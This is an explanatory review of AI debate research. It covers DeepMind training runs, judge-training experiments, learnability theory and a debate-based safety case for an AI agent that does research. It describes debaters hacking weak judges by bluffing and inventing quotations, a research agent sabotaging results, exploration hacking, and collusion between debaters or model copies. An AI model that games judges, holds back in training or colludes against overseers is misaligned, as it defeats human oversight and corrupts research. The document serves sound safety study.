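To test whether weaker judges need more debate, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems by itself. Training without a critic quickly led to judge hacking. A critique slowed this, and a critique followed by a rebuttal from Alice slowed it further. With the rebuttal, Alice became nearly as accurate as when she trained with the normal judge and a critique alone.

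The rebuttal didn't help the normal judge, which was already doing well. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

The researchers had hoped for better arguments. With the weaker judge, Bob often bluffed, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the problem. Alice answered with bold type, capital letters and accusations. Even so, her rebuttal seemed to turn the judge's attention back to the mathematics, and her original solutions improved.

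### Word limits

All these debate runs limited Bob's visible critique to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted points for exceeding the limit. His private reasoning had no limit. In preliminary runs without a limit on the critique, his critiques grew much longer, he won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. If Bob always wins, Alice earns nothing whether her solution is right or wrong, so she has no reward signal to learn from.

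Alice's accuracy was similar under all three word limits, though at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. A word limit also stops Bob from explaining a subtle error properly, so the judge may miss it. Kenton and colleagues think that current models will hack the judge by default unless the rules restrict them, and that finding looser restrictions that still work is an important goal.

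Other changes to the game did not help. Hacking came faster when the judge compared two solutions and rewarded the better one than when it judged single solutions. Splitting Alice's solution into short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. Neither allowing draws nor using a critic that wasn't being trained did better than having no critic.

This last result seems to contradict Arcadia Alignment's finding that an ordinary critic was enough. The difference may be how long the proposer has to adapt. Choosing the best of 20 solutions may not reveal what a fixed critic overlooks, while thousands of training examples might. But the DeepMind test was preliminary and its fixed critics were different models from Alice, so the question remains open.

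### Why the two training experiments disagree

Debate kept the judge reliable in the DeepMind experiment, while in the Qwen experiment the judge rejected more and more right solutions.

| | Google DeepMind | Qwen experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-30B |
| Problems | Hard for the debater at the start | Mostly within the debater's ability |
| Longest critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or very roughly 575 words |
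| Critic's reward | For getting solutions rejected | For getting solutions rejected |
| Last speaker in the shortest debate | Critic | Critic |

The critic had a one-sided reward and the last word in both experiments, so neither feature can explain the difference on its own. The word limit is the best-supported explanation, since DeepMind's critic also came to dominate when it had no word limit. The judges may matter too, because a weaker judge is less able to recognize a false objection.

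Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, and they think this is why its developers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Easy problems may also encourage dishonest critiques. If 95% of solutions are right, only one critique in 20 can win honestly, compared with about one in three if 65% are right, so the critic has more to gain from finding real errors when the problems are hard. Nobody has yet varied the difficulty while keeping the word limit and the judge the same, which would show how much each contributes.

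### Training the judge

The judge did not learn from experience in either experiment. A 2026 version of the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits tested the effect of letting it learn. The judge was a small neural network that saw only four of the 36 squares in each image of a digit, item of clothing or everyday object. In consultancy, a search program named an answer and chose all four squares. In debate, it chose two and an opponent chose the other two. The main measure was how often the first program's answer was right.

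With a fixed judge, making the consultant stronger lowered accuracy by 3 to 23 percentage points, depending on the set of images, because a stronger consultant could find the rare combinations of squares that misled the judge. When the consultant had an opponent, accuracy stayed within about four points of its starting level. But averaging the judge's verdicts over random choices of squares did about as well as debate, so the opponent mainly kept the consultant from exploiting the judge and added little information.

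The researchers then trained the judge on the choices the programs made against it. When the judge could also see the named answer, its accuracy on the digits was 94.4% with consultancy and 94.1% with the best form of debate. It had learned mostly to believe the named answer, though it could still catch some lies. Training had removed the weaknesses that the consultant exploited, so adding an opponent helped little.

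Debate failed when the opponent also had to name an answer before the squares appeared. The two sides often named the same answer, so neither had a reason to choose informative squares. A judge who saw only the squares was right 58% of the time, no better than with random squares. Letting the opponent name its answer after seeing all four squares raised the judge's accuracy to 88%.

These debaters could only point to evidence, not explain it, so the experiment is a poor test of arguments that supply reasoning the judge would otherwise have to do. Training the judge also required correct answers. A developer using debate would have correct answers for only some questions and would have to hope that the judge's new skills carry over to the rest.

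### When the debaters have to learn what convinces the judge

The main theorems about debate assume that debaters already know how to play well, but in training they have to learn this from verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study this learning problem in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. In each round the debaters see a new question, propose an answer, exchange arguments and receive a verdict. They know what kinds of judge are possible but not which one they face, and they never see the right answer.

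In ordinary learning of this kind, k wrong labels cause about k extra mistakes, plus smaller terms. In debate, wrong verdicts can cause many more. For any number d above 1, Lechner and colleagues construct a problem that the best deterministic learner masters after d mistakes if every verdict is right. If k verdicts are wrong, every learner makes at least a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. With d = 20, ten wrong verdicts could therefore lead to on the order of 200 mistakes. These are worst cases, and real training may not behave this way, but they show that a low rate of judging errors doesn't guarantee a low rate of wrong answers.

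Lechner and colleagues also find problems that competing debaters never learn to solve but cooperating debaters learn to solve after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters can choose arguments to find out what the judge accepts rather than to win the current round.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, report experiments with prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to defeat obfuscated arguments. The trained agents settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Training can fail to find a good strategy even when that strategy is the best one available.

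### What a safety case needs besides a good reward

A developer would need more than a reliable judge to show that a system trained through debate is safe to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else the developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The paper's safety case concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research by producing false results.

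The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Staff send it a research question, it works for perhaps 12 hours and returns a paper, and they then reset the data centre. The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
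3. The error rate stays low while the agent is in use.
4. Errors at that rate cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim fails if the agent holds back during training, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, it might know a strong counterargument but never use it, so training never reinforces it. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule this out. They suggest freezing Alice and training Bob further. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is evidence that she wasn't holding back. DeepMind's games between earlier and later versions check something similar, but they can't reveal a strategy that no version ever tried. The two sides might also collude. Kenton and colleagues warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides are trying to win, and they rely on starting with models that aren't already misaligned enough to cooperate against the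 judge.

The second claim covers the need for a good reward signal, which requires human judgements without large systematic errors and a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments. If an AI model stands in for the human judges, the developer also has to show that it imitates them faithfully. Finally, small errors in individual judgements must not change the conclusions, although Buhl and colleagues regard this condition as more important for usefulness than for safety. In their protocol, a question that fails it gets no answer.

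For the third claim, debate and training continue during use. Debaters argue over every action the agent takes, and the developer regularly trains the agent on the verdicts. This limits how far the agent's behaviour can drift, but it only works if the agent can't do serious damage between rounds of training.

The fourth claim depends on how errors are distributed. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per paper, one in 1,000 actions is bad on average, and sabotage requires ten bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more bad actions on one paper is about one in nine million. But an agent that behaves perfectly on 999 papers and takes only bad actions on the next has the same average error rate. The developer therefore has to limit the errors within each run as well as the average. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop the agent from spreading a plan over several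 runs, though copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

The training experiments mainly test the first two claims, and only in mathematics. Even with debate, the DeepMind model got about a quarter of the new problems wrong. Many of these errors were probably honest failures on hard problems, but Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so the errors still count against the second claim.

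*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases, including the one by Buhl and colleagues, by comparing them with practice in industries that have long used safety cases. Engineers in those industries consider possible harms throughout a system's life, while alignment safety cases tend to justify a finished system just before it is used. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is not strong with current techniques. They offer it as a list of what research still has to supply, and exploration guarantees are one of the largest gaps.
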